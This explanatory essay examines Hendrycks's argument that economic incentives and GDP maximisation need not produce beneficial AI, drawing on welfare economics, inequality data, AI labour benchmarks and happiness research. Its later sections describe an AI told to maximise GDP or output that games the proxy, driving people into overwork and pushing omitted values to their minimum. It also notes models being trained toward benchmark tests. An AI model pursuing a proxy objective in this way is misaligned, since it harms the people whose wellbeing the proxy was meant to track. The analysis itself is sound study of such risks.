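# Why maximising GDP need not produce beneficial AI

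## The textbook's argument about markets, growth and AI

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. When economists speak of growth, they usually mean a rise in GDP after inflation. Many people take growth as a sign that life is getting better. They are using GDP, which can be measured, as a proxy for wellbeing, which is hard to measure. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for them. Philosophers disagree about whether it depends on happiness, satisfied preferences or a list of objective goods, but it differs from GDP on all of these accounts.

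Dan Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, applies this distinction to artificial intelligence (AI). Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. CRC Press released his textbook in 2024, in a first edition dated 2025. Its section on "The Economic Engine" opens by asking what would happen if people let the economy decide what AI systems will be like. The answer takes about fifteen pages and passes through welfare economics, inequality and the measurement of happiness. Its skeleton is short:

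1. Businesses supply most of the investment in AI, so economic incentives shape what AI developers build.
2. Markets turn self-interest into efficient outcomes only under strict conditions, and AI puts several of those conditions under strain.
3. Growth has greatly improved human lives, but profit, GDP and wellbeing can still come apart.
4. It is therefore risky to let economic incentives alone set the goals of AI systems.

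This conclusion is modest enough that someone who favours moderately regulated markets could accept all of it. Hendrycks calls growth "often a worthy goal", and he warns about "largely unregulated markets" determining AI's goals "entirely". *The Economic Engine*, the book's companion page, claims only that AI guided by economic incentives "might also undermine wellbeing in some ways".

### When markets are efficient

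The argument for trusting the market with AI draws on the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. The theorem is that, given some strong assumptions, people trading in a free market will reach a Pareto efficient allocation of goods, meaning that any change that helped one person would hurt another. Intuitively, if two people could both gain from a further exchange, they would make it, so no such exchange is left once trading has stopped.

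The argument depends almost entirely on its assumptions, of which Hendrycks lists eight. Anyone can enter the market. No seller is big enough to raise prices alone, and no buyer is big enough to lower them alone. No producer privately holds a pivotal technology. Everyone has perfect information. One person's consumption doesn't affect anyone else. Consumers always want more of at least one good. Finally, the state enforces property rights and contracts.

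No real market meets every condition on this list, so the main question is whether AI makes the departures worse. It might increase market power. Training a large model costs a great deal up front, while serving one more user costs little, so a single company with many customers has lower average costs than several companies with a few customers each. A company that built an AI better than people at most tasks would also control a technology pivotal to many industries. AI might also worsen problems with information. Companies already build detailed profiles of their customers, and Hendrycks imagines lenders using AI to find the people most likely to accept unfair loan terms. He concedes that such manipulation is not technically a market failure.

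The forecast of concentration is open to dispute. In *Satya Nadella*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive said he does not expect a single winner among AI models, because corporate buyers insist on several suppliers and open-source models will constrain closed ones. Nadella has an interest in giving that answer. Still, high fixed costs do not by themselves produce a monopoly, and the textbook claims only that they might contribute to one.

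Even a market that met all eight conditions would guarantee only efficiency. An allocation in which one person owns almost everything can be Pareto efficient, since any transfer to the others leaves the owner worse off. This is why Hendrycks also discusses inequality. He reproduces estimates from a RAND Corporation working paper in which the median American adult with an income received $36,000 in 2018, and would have received $57,000 if inequality had stayed at its 1975 level. That comparison assumes that the economy would have grown just as much under the more equal distribution. The estimates also fit poorly with his remark that average wages have barely risen, since they show the median income rising 38% after inflation, from $26,000 to $36,000. Inequality still grew, because the average income of the top 1% more than quadrupled.

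The economist Anton Korinek raised a more damaging objection to the use of the theorem before the textbook appeared. In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he pointed out that the theorem concerns the distribution of existing resources. It does not apply to technological progress, so it gives no reason to expect a free market to choose the innovations society most needs. Hendrycks objects that markets for AI fail to meet the theorem's conditions. If Korinek is right, the theorem would have no bearing on whether companies are building the right AI even if those markets met every condition.

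Some useful research earns too little reward because inventors' ideas benefit people who never pay for them. An invention can also take away the livelihoods of workers who had no say in it, and the inventor does not bear that loss. Korinek still sees a role for prices, observing that the market will supply eggs from humanely kept hens if enough customers want them. But prices can reflect only what customers know about, and many things that people value are never sold. He adds that market value tends to win when it conflicts with ethical values, because people's scruples differ and the person with the fewest will take the business that others decline.

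### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit of an economic activity that falls on people who are not party to it. The textbook's example is a factory in Irwindale, California, that made Sriracha chilli sauce. Residents complained that the fumes irritated their eyes and lungs. They received no automatic compensation, so the price of the sauce did not include the harm to them, and the factory had no financial reason to prevent it. Locals sued in 2013 and the factory installed filters. Economists' other remedies include taxes on the harmful activity and property rights that the parties can bargain over.

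For AI, Hendrycks lists greenhouse gas emissions from training, the displacement of workers, misuse, accidents and the loss of control over advanced systems. Emissions harm people directly, as factory fumes do, but displaced workers lose because an innovation changes wages and prices, which economists call a pecuniary externality. Some economists regard such losses as mere redistribution that governments could in principle undo. Korinek answers that taxes and transfers distort behaviour in practice, so nobody can judge the efficiency of an innovation separately from its effect on who gets what. That seems right, but it makes displacement a problem of compensation, whereas a catastrophic accident would leave nobody able to compensate the victims.

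The possibility of accidents raises the problem of moral hazard, in which people take more risks because others will bear part of the loss. For example, people handle their phones less carefully when they are insured. Bankruptcy gives companies similar protection, because a company that breaks no law can at worst be dissolved, however much damage it does. Hendrycks gives an example that he admits is extreme. A company is close to inventing an AI that would multiply its profits a thousandfold and make every employee a thousand times richer, but it estimates a 0.1% chance of an accident that would kill large numbers of people. He says that most people would refuse to risk catastrophe for the modest economic gains they would receive, while the company might well go ahead.

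Some invented numbers make the mechanism plain. Let the company be worth $100 million today and $100 billion if the AI works. If the accident happens, the company goes bankrupt and is worth nothing. The expected value of going ahead is

0.999 × $100 billion + 0.001 × $0 = $99.9 billion,

against $100 million for stopping. The damage to everyone else does not appear in the sum at all. The company's answer is the same whether the accident would kill ten people or ten million.

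Suppose instead that the company had to pay for all the damage, *D*. It would then go ahead only if 0.999 × $100 billion − 0.001 × *D* exceeded $100 million, which means *D* would have to be below $99.8 trillion, or about a year of world output. With a prize this large, even a company liable for all the damage would risk all but the very worst catastrophes. A smaller prize than the textbook's would show the moral hazard better. If success doubled the company's value to $200 million, a company with limited liability would still accept the gamble at any level of damage, while one that paid in full would refuse if the damage exceeded $99.8 billion.

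Outsiders would refuse the original gamble mostly because of who wins and who loses. An outsider who gains *g* if the AI works and loses *l* if it fails should decline when *l* is more than 999 times *g*, which is easy to believe when the gain is a slightly higher income and the loss is their life. The employees face the same danger but stand to make a fortune. An extra dollar also tends to add less to a rich person's life than to a poor person's, so $99.9 billion going to a few people adds less to wellbeing than the same sum spread across many.

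Bankruptcy caps a company's financial loss, but an accident on this scale could also kill its staff and owners, which gives them a motive for care that was absent at the factory in Irwindale. Legal liability is the natural way to make companies bear their own risks, but the same cap limits it, because a company worth $100 million cannot pay $99.8 billion. Liability can encourage caution up to the value of the company's assets, but beyond that, pressure to be careful has to be applied before the accident.

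Korinek described the same asymmetry for individual researchers. A researcher with a real chance of creating the most powerful AI ever built can expect fame, power and money. They may also be overconfident about controlling it, and could be tempted to impose a small risk of extinction on humanity. He noted that the risks add up across teams. If a hundred teams each took an independent 0.1% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%.

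### Profit, GDP and wellbeing

The chapter conflates three separate claims: that companies maximise profit rather than GDP, that GDP is not wellbeing, and that an AI told to maximise GDP could do harm. This is clearest where Hendrycks writes that the economic system rewards AI systems that "optimize for economic growth". The system rewards AI systems that make money for their owners, which often adds to growth but need not.

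One of his examples shows how AI can raise a seller's profit without any growth, at the buyer's expense. A buyer would pay up to $20 for a book, the seller would accept as little as $10, and the price is $15. Each side gains $5, because the buyer pays $5 less than the most they would pay and the seller receives $5 more than the least they would accept. The sum of these gains, $10, is the social surplus. If the seller then gets an AI that predicts exactly how much each buyer is willing to pay, the price rises to $20, the seller's gain doubles and the buyer's disappears. The social surplus is still $10, and output after inflation is unchanged because the economy has still produced one book.

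The warning about economic incentives rests on this gap between profit and wellbeing and on the market failures that cause it. The warning would hold even if GDP tracked wellbeing perfectly, because companies pursue profit rather than GDP. But because GDP and wellbeing differ, the warning cannot be dismissed by assuming that growth will make up for any harm done in pursuit of profit. The thought experiment about an AI told to maximise GDP supports the chapter's separate warning against giving AI a mere proxy for wellbeing as its goal. It is not evidence about what AI companies are doing now.

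The case for growth still deserves some respect. According to Korinek, average material living standards in advanced countries have risen more than tenfold since the Industrial Revolution. Hendrycks notes that people in richer countries tend to live longer, and that a growing society can build a new hospital, a school and a cultural centre where a stagnant one would have to choose. Anyone who argues against relying on incentives alone has to acknowledge gains of that size, as Hendrycks does.

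### Economic yardsticks for AI

OpenAI's history is consistent with the argument's opening step, that business money shapes AI, but does not prove it. The company behind ChatGPT began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft now owns 27% of its stock after investing $13.8 billion. Over nine annual tax filings, OpenAI changed its mission statement six times, and the last version dropped every reference to safety. OpenAI said the new words serve the same goal of benefiting humanity, and the filings cannot show that investors caused the change. OpenAI's spending does not reveal its motive either. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), acknowledges "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and attributes this to a belief in "universal prosperity". This is not how a company out for quick profit behaves, but an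 investor who expected an enormous payoff later would spend in the same way.

The AI industry uses economic language in defining and measuring success. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which sets a threshold of ability. The same sentence states the mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but the charter does not specify how to measure that benefit.

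OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a test named after GDP. Its designers chose the nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, picked 44 occupations within them, and had experienced professionals write 1,320 tasks. Experts from the same occupations then compare the AI's work with a human's without knowing which is which. An AI that drafts a nursing care plan does well if the graders like the document, and nobody checks what happens to a patient. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham report in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that by February 2026 the best model matched or beat the human professional on 74% of tasks. They caution that the tasks are isolated and tidy, so a high score does not mean AI can do whole jobs.

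Hendrycks has helped to build a measure of this kind. He is a senior author of *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most from an online marketplace, that took professionals 29 hours on average. The main score is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, and another score adds up the dollar value of the projects completed. The best agent's main score was 2.5% at the launch in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% in mid-2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), and the table in its *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's score as 41.3%. This is very fast progress in the ability to do paid work, but the index doesn't measure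 whether the work was worth doing or who collects the money.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Max Kan, Andrew Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that covers the fields where the most advanced AI is most valuable. Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to select tasks by their share of GDP. They leave out government and real estate and include quantitative trading, chip design, biology and AI alignment. This choice is reasonable for tracking frontier models. But value here depends partly on who can justify paying for the best models, and the textbook objected to money as a measure of social value because the preferences of wealthier people count for more.

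These tests measure what AI can do, and none of them gives an AI the goal of raising GDP. But a test can become a training target without anyone announcing it. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could do better on GDPval, and it did. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Kelly Hong, Greg Burnham and Lynette Bye (2026) count training to the test among the reasons why AI's scores have run ahead of its economic impact. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two strongest, on tasks from her own research organisation, and none met the standard the organisation expects of employees.

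Nadella's preferred test avoids that weakness because it measures the economy, not the model. He dismissed companies' announcements that they have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and told Patel, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." At that rate the world economy would double in a little over seven years, against 35 years at 2%. He reasoned that the industries that use AI should be the main winners, and that any gains they made would show up in growth. This is a sensible check on hype, and much harder to fake than a test score, but how well it measures whether AI is doing people good depends on how closely GDP follows the way their lives are going.

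## What GDP counts and how closely it follows wellbeing

An activity that nobody pays for usually adds nothing to GDP. Statisticians make some exceptions, such as public services, which they mostly value at what they cost to provide. A father who looks after his toddler at home adds nothing to GDP by doing so. If he takes a job and hires a childminder, GDP rises by what he produces and by the childminder's fee, though the toddler gets no more care than before.

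Pollution, accidents and natural disasters can even raise GDP because people spend money on repairs and clean-up, according to *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that tracks the benefits of AI to consumers. For example, American GDP included the filters that stopped the fumes from the chilli sauce factory in Irwindale as investment, but nothing was subtracted for the fumes themselves.

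Hendrycks suggests that a free AI tutor might help millions of people to learn yet add very little to GDP, while an AI that helps firms to trade shares within fractions of a second might add a lot to GDP and do little for anyone's wellbeing. If the tutor's pupils become more productive, though, part of the benefit will appear in GDP years later, as Hendrycks says of education generally. And the trading firms would have to add to GDP in ways such as buying computers and charging for their services, because statisticians do not count a pure gain from buying low and selling high as output. Still, the tutor's value to its pupils could easily be a hundred times its contribution to GDP.

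### What free AI is worth to its users

Economists have tried to measure the benefit that GDP misses when an AI service is free or cheap. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users of AI a single question each: would they give up all AI tools for a month in return for a certain sum? The survey drew the sum at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers,

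Pr(accept) = Λ(α + β ln *p*),

where *p* is the offer, α and β are numbers estimated from the data, and Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The curve gives the share of users who would refuse each offer, and the area under that share from $0 to $500 is the average compensation that users would need.

In March 2026 the average user valued AI at $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users, that gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The figure is net of any subscription, because someone who gives up AI also stops paying for it. For comparison, the main AI companies took in an estimated $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since put the surplus at $183 billion for July 2026. The growth came from new users, while the average user's valuation fell slightly after March.

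Individual valuations varied widely around the average. Half of the users in March said they would give up AI for about $11 a month, while 12% of respondents turned down even $500. If those refusals were sincere, the cap at $500 makes the total too low. But the question was hypothetical, so respondents lost no money by refusing. *GDP-B*, an earlier paper by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, valued Facebook and smartphone cameras using experiments that gave people a financial reason to answer honestly. The AI estimate also leaves out harms such as addiction and the loss of expertise. And a student might demand a large sum to give up a chatbot mainly because classmates have one, in which case the class as a whole could be no better off than before chatbots existed.

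Even so, the finding counts against the view that GDP overstates the benefits of new technology, because here GDP misses one. In a paper summarised in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, Philip Trammell and the economist Charles I. Jones argue that this is a general failing of GDP. In 1836 Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world, died of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. No income could have bought him the cure, and comparing incomes then and now does not capture that difference.

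Trammell and Jones look instead at what people will pay to stay alive. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000 each year, they value a statistical life at $10 million. Trammell and Jones track how this value has changed, allow for the fact that money matters less to people who have more of it, and estimate that an American's lifetime wellbeing has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940. Measures that rely on consumption show only a doubling. Trammell and Jones call their calculation "just suggestive", and on less favourable assumptions about interest rates or the growth in the value of life, wellbeing barely rises or even falls. People may also pay more to avoid death because fewer of them believe in heaven, rather than because their lives are better.

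### Who gets the gains

GDP is a total, so it is the same whoever receives the money. When the bookseller's AI raised the price from $15 to $20, it moved $5 from the buyer to the shop's owner. Suppose the buyer has an income of $20,000, the owner has an income of $2 million, and wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. An extra dollar then adds to wellbeing in proportion to 1/income. The buyer loses about 5/20,000, or 0.00025 units of wellbeing, and the owner gains about 5/2,000,000, or 0.0000025 units, a hundredth as much. The owner would have to gain about $500 to make up for the buyer's loss. Nominal GDP, which is not corrected for inflation, rises by $5 even though output has not risen.

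The factor of a hundred depends on using a logarithmic curve, but the loss would exceed the gain on any curve where money matters less to the rich. Now suppose a second buyer would pay at most $12 for the book, and so goes without it when everyone faces a price of $15. If the AI offers them the book for $12, the seller makes $2 more than the least they would have accepted, and both output and social surplus rise. The buyer is no better off, because they paid exactly what the book is worth to them. So GDP can grow, even after adjusting for inflation, through a trade that harms nobody but gives buyers none of the benefit.

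Estimates differ on how much of America's growth has gone to the rich. Hendrycks writes that the top 1% of income earners captured nearly all the wealth gains of the past five decades. Brookings' *Measuring income inequality* compares the two leading sets of income estimates, and neither shows gains that concentrated. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman find that the top 1%'s share of income after taxes and transfers rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% in 2019. Gerald Auten and David Splinter find that it rose from 8% to 9%.

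If average income tripled over the period, from 100 to 300, these shares give a rough division of the gains. On the Piketty team's figures, the income of the top 1% rose from 9 to 45, which is 36 of the total gain of 200, or 18%. On Auten and Splinter's figures, it rose from 8 to 27, which is just under 10% of the gain. Hendrycks may mean wealth literally, and top wealth shares may well have risen faster. But if American wealth had tripled and the top 1% had taken 90% of the increase, they would now own at least 60% of the country's wealth, which is far above mainstream estimates.

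Both teams start from the same tax returns, and nobody disputes that the incomes on those returns have become much more concentrated. But a lot of national income never appears on a tax return, so researchers have to decide who received it. Auten and Splinter (2019), in *Top 1 Percent Income Shares*, showed how much such decisions matter, with three methods putting the top 1%'s share of income in 2014 at 21.5%, 16.7% and 13.1%. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2023), in *Comment on Auten and Splinter (2023)*, objected that Auten and Splinter can find a flat trend in the top 1%'s share only by assuming that the unobserved income has become much more equally distributed. Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023) quotes Auten and Splinter's reply that they rely mainly on data and that other assumptions barely change the result.

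The dispute continues, and Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, trace three-quarters of the disagreement to eight differences in method. According to Equitable Growth's *New research doesn’t overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality*, both teams find that inequality dipped in the 1970s and then rose. The textbook's estimates start in 1975, near the low point, which makes the rise look larger. "Nearly all" is wrong on both teams' figures. Hendrycks's broader point, that a growing total can hide an unequal division, holds on the Piketty team's figures but is much weaker on Auten and Splinter's.

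### Comparing countries

The best evidence that GDP is a good guide to wellbeing, despite these omissions, comes from *Beyond GDP?*, a working paper by Jones and Klenow (2010, revised 2015). They imagine a person who will live a whole life as a random resident of some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, how much they will work or when they will die. They define *λ* as the factor by which consumption in the United States would have to be multiplied to make a random American life exactly as attractive as a random life in that other country. If *λ* is 0.9 for France, life there is as good as life in a United States where everyone consumes 10% less.

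In the simple version of the model, a year of life is worth

*u* = *ū* + log *c* + *v* − ½*σ*²,

where *c* is average consumption, *v* is the value of leisure, and *σ*² is the variance of log consumption, a measure of inequality. Inequality lowers the value because the logarithm makes a loss hurt more than an equal gain helps. The constant *ū* settles how much it is worth to be alive at all, and Jones and Klenow choose it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million. If life expectancy is *e*, a whole life is worth *e* × *u*.

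Multiplying American consumption by *λ* adds log *λ* to each year, so the two lives are equally good when *e*₀(*u*₀ + log *λ*) = *e* × *u*, where the zeros mark American values. Solving for log *λ* gives

log *λ* = [(*e* − *e*₀)/*e*₀] × *u* + (log *c* − log *c*₀) + (*v* − *v*₀) − ½(*σ*² − *σ*₀²).

The four terms are the contributions of life expectancy, consumption, leisure and inequality. For their main results, Jones and Klenow use household surveys from 13 countries and a fuller formula. This formula adds a term for inequality in working hours and splits consumption into income and the fraction of income consumed. France's income per person was 67% of the American level, and the other terms adjust that figure as follows.

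| | United States | France | Effect on France's log *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 77.4 | 80.1 | +0.155 |
| Consumption as a share of income | 0.897 | 0.790 | −0.152 |
| Annual hours worked per person | 877 | 535 | +0.083 |
| Inequality of consumption (standard deviation of logs) | 0.538 | 0.422 | +0.102 |
| Inequality of hours worked (standard deviation) | 1,091 | 747 | +0.124 |

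The effects add up to 0.312, which multiplies France's 67% by about 1.37 and brings it to 92% of the American level. Judged by GDP per person alone, the French seemed a third worse off than Americans, and these effects close most of that gap.

Across the 13 countries, though, the correlation between *λ* and GDP per person (both in logs) is 0.98, even though the typical country's *λ* differs from its relative income by about 35%. Incomes in the sample vary by a factor of more than 64, so differences of that size barely affect the overall pattern, but they can change the order of countries that are close in the ranking. Russia's income per person was 29% higher than Mexico's, but Mexico came out slightly ahead on *λ*, largely because life expectancy was only 67 years in Russia, compared with 74 in Mexico.

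Some of the correlation is built in, because consumption is both the largest part of GDP in all these countries and one of the ingredients of *λ*. Jones and Klenow also leave out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom, any of which might weaken the relationship. Many people would also reject the way their formula weights each lost year of life by how good a year is in that country. It rates a year in Malawi very low, so low life expectancy reduces Malawi's *λ* less than South Africa's, even though life expectancy was 50 in Malawi and 61 in South Africa. But the correlation is so high that it could weaken considerably and remain strong. Over time, GDP growth may even understate gains in wellbeing. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, *λ* grew by an average of 3.1% a year and income by 2.1%, a gap that arose mostly because people were living longer.

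The Preston curve plots countries' life expectancy against their GDP per person. Life expectancy is not part of GDP, so this comparison avoids the built-in correlation. The curve rises steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones, so poor countries seem to have most to gain from growth. Hendrycks adds that world life expectancy has risen from just below 40 at the start of the twentieth century to about 70. He cites the economist Amartya Sen's suggestion that growth improves health by reducing poverty and paying for healthcare.

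O’Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, doesn't read the curve as evidence for growth, arguing that the countries which industrialised first were also the first to adopt better sanitation and medicine, and that improvements in life expectancy did not depend on GDP. O’Connor is right to warn that the curve alone doesn't establish cause and effect, but it is hard to believe that GDP played no part, since sewers and clinics cost money. Poor countries probably gained both from growth and from techniques that others had already invented.

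### Whether growth makes people happier

O'Connor mainly discusses a puzzle that the economist Richard Easterlin described in 1974. At any given time, richer people report being happier than poorer people, and people in richer countries report being happier than people in poorer ones. But over the long run, happiness does not seem to rise more in countries that grow faster. The usual explanation is that people judge their incomes against other people's, so they don't become happier when everyone's income rises.

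*The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025) estimates long-run trends in life satisfaction and GDP per person for 54 countries, over an average of 28 years. An extra percentage point of annual growth was associated with an extra 0.001 points of life satisfaction a year on a scale from 1 to 10, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An extra percentage point of growth for 70 years would make a country's income roughly twice what it would otherwise be and, at this rate, add 0.07 points to life satisfaction. In data covering 96 countries over a shorter period, the corresponding annual increase in life satisfaction was 0.002 points.

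These estimates exclude formerly communist countries whose surveys began too late to record the collapse of their economies, because growth there was largely a recovery. According to O'Connor, even the largest of the pair's estimates implies that an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about a century to raise satisfaction by one point. But by that estimate, doubling a country's income would add about 0.7 points, which is not negligible, so the choice of sample matters a lot.

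*Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2008) presents the main case against the paradox. Stevenson and Wolfers related wellbeing to the logarithm of income and found similar slopes within countries, between countries, and within the same country over time. They found no income level beyond which wellbeing stopped rising with income. They argue that earlier researchers had too little data to detect the link and mistook this for evidence that no link existed, but they acknowledge that their own estimates of change over time are the least certain. Easterlin and O'Connor reply that critics measure booms and recessions, when happiness and income do move together, whereas the paradox concerns trends lasting decades. This is a good reply to studies of short periods, but it means that testing the paradox requires long series of comparable surveys, which few countries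 have.

In the newest challenge, *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) suggests that people may feel better but rate their lives by a stricter standard, so surveys may not show the improvement. Many surveys ask respondents to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. Someone whose life has improved may still answer 7 if their idea of the best possible life has improved too.

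To correct for this, Prati and Senik used American surveys that also asked people where they had stood five years earlier. In 1959 the average answer was 6.58. In 1964 people remembered their 1959 position as 5.92. By interviewing 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, they estimated that people remember their past satisfaction as 0.12 too low, which brings the remembered figure to 6.04. The 1959 average was therefore 6.58 on the 1959 ladder and 6.04 on the 1964 ladder, so each rung had grown by about 9%, assuming that the bottom of the ladder had not moved. The average answer in 1964 was 6.81, which equals 7.42 on the 1959 ladder. Repeating this up to 2008 gives an average of about 17, roughly two and a half times the starting level, or about double the starting level if the whole ladder moved up without stretching.

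The method chains together many comparisons that rely on memory, so a small error in recall is repeated in each one. People who believe in progress, for example, may remember their old lives as worse than they felt at the time. The researchers found that people's recall of their incomes was no more biased after two years than after one, but this is less reassuring about their recall of happiness. They also concede that no study has separated two explanations: people may rate their lives by tougher standards as they get richer, or they may adapt and stop enjoying the extra wealth. Their series shows how American wellbeing would have changed if the first explanation were right.

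O'Connor, writing four months later, argues that the evidence favours Easterlin on balance. He points out that happiness rose over long periods in most countries, but the size of the rise had little to do with growth, in poor countries as well as rich ones. If people were rating their happiness by stricter standards, that could explain this only if standards rose fastest where economies grew fastest. That is plausible, but Prati and Senik's long series covers only the United States. O'Connor also reports that growth is more likely to accompany rising happiness where inequality is stable or falling and social ties do not weaken. The cause therefore remains disputed, and the textbook is right to describe the evidence as mixed.

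The textbook does overstate the American puzzle. Hendrycks says that happiness there has not risen significantly in "the last few decades" despite a tenfold increase in real GDP and a fourfold increase per person, but growth on that scale took seven or eight decades. According to Prati and Senik, GDP per person almost tripled in the 49 years from 1959 to 2008. And if GDP grew tenfold while GDP per person grew fourfold, the population must have grown two and a half times, which took from 1940 to 2020. Over any period that most readers would have in mind, GDP grew considerably less than tenfold, and GDP per person considerably less than fourfold.

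Even the firmest result here, the correlation of 0.98, compares whole countries. Rich countries differ from poor ones in their sewers, schools, courts and safety nets as well as their output, and they became rich through a mixture of activities, some of which did people far more good than others. The correlation is a good reason to expect that a country with a much higher GDP per person is a better place to live, but it does not show that every way of raising GDP makes a country better. A government could add a billion dollars to GDP by treating infections, or by allowing more oil spills and paying people to clean them up.

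## What happens when GDP becomes a target

Suppose a government told an AI to raise GDP as far as possible. Hendrycks imagines such a system promoting industries that use a lot of natural resources, or encouraging a culture of overwork. GDP might rise while people became less happy and their surroundings got worse, even though the AI was doing exactly what the government asked. The correlation of 0.98 between GDP and welfare would not offer much reassurance, because it comes from economies that nobody was managing by GDP alone.

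### Proxy gaming

The textbook explains this kind of failure, called proxy gaming, in an earlier chapter on the safety of individual AI systems. Proxy gaming means scoring well on a proxy in ways that do not serve the goal it stands for, or that harm it. For example, in 1902 the French colonial administration in Hanoi feared that rats breeding in the city's new sewers would cause an outbreak of plague, so it offered a bounty for every rat killed and accepted a tail as proof. Some people cut off the tails and let the rats go, and others bred rats for the money. Tails would have been good evidence of dead rats before the bounty, but these responses eventually made a higher tail count a sign that there were more rats.

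This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Hendrycks explains the law in terms of optimisation pressure, which is the total effort and ability that people or machines put into raising a measure. The pressure grows with the reward, the skill of whoever is chasing it, and the time they have had. If the bounty had been tiny, people might have killed rats without breeding them, because breeding them takes trouble.

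People often shorten Goodhart's law to the slogan that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Hendrycks thinks this is too simple, because some proxies withstand more optimisation pressure than others. How well GDP works as a target therefore depends partly on how hard someone optimises for it.

A small example shows why. A person has 16 waking hours a day and works *h* of them, and their output equals the hours they work. Their wellbeing depends on output and free time, with diminishing returns to both:

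*W* = ln *h* + ln(16 − *h*).

An extra hour of work changes wellbeing at the rate 1/*h* − 1/(16 − *h*), which is positive below 8 hours and negative above, so wellbeing peaks at 8 hours with a value of 4.16. In data on people who work less than 8 hours, the rank correlation between output and wellbeing would be perfect, because anyone who produced more would also be better off. But an AI told to maximise output would increase work beyond 8 hours. Wellbeing would drop to 3.87 at 12 hours and 2.71 at 15, and it would fall without limit as free time approached zero.

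Most of the damage occurs at the longest hours. Going from 8 hours to 9 lowers wellbeing by 0.016, while going from 14 to 15 lowers it by 0.62, about forty times as much. Optimising a good proxy moderately can be almost harmless, and the data from below 8 hours don't show what optimising it much harder would do.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has *L* attributes that people value, and wellbeing *U* rises with each of them. Limited resources require the state of the world, *s*, to satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with each attribute. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes and maximises it within this limit.

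If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce one a little further and use the freed resources for something its objective does mention. This might be tolerable if the lowest value were not very low. The main theorem gives conditions under which it is disastrous. It assumes that, for every level of wellbeing *u*, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as *u* is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Then the robot will eventually push wellbeing below any given *u*, however low, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the objective mentions. If the sets are not compact, the theorem does not guarantee this result.

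Given some technical conditions, the sets are compact if returns diminish, meaning that the benefit of a little more of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The overworked person is a simple case of the model, with two attributes, a fixed budget of hours and an objective that omits free time.

An economy meets only some of these assumptions. GDP leaves out things that people value, diminishing returns are plausible, and some of the omitted things, such as the climate, could become very bad. But the model has a fixed limit on resources, whereas new inventions can give people both more output and more free time. In the model, better health only uses up resources, although healthy people also produce more. And no existing economy contains an agent that pursues one fixed measure without limit. The theorem is therefore a much better guide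 to an AI told to maximise GDP than to a market economy.

### Officials rewarded for growth

China is the closest thing to a real test, because the careers of its local officials have depended partly on economic growth. Researchers have found evidence that officials responded both by exaggerating output and by increasing it in ways that harmed things GDP leaves out.

In China, local governments pay the staff of local statistical offices and decide on their promotions. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared the provinces' GDP figures with the national figure, which the National Bureau of Statistics calculates separately. From the mid-2000s, the provincial figures added up to about 5% more than the national one. The excess was in industrial output and investment, for which officials had targets to meet, while the consumption figures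 matched closely.

The Bureau corrects for exaggeration, but Chen and colleagues argue that it has corrected too little since 2008. Using the tax authority's records of value-added tax, they estimated that the growth rate from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points below the official one. They also predicted each province's GDP from electricity use, rail freight, satellite images of lights at night and other indicators, based on their relationship with GDP before 2008. The two methods produced similar patterns of corrections across the provinces.

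The second method could mislead if the economy had shifted towards services, which need less electricity and freight. Rewards for growth also cannot explain every discrepancy, because in the mid-1990s the provinces' figures added up to 4 to 6% less than the national figure. But the later errors affected the quantities that helped officials' careers, probably not by chance.

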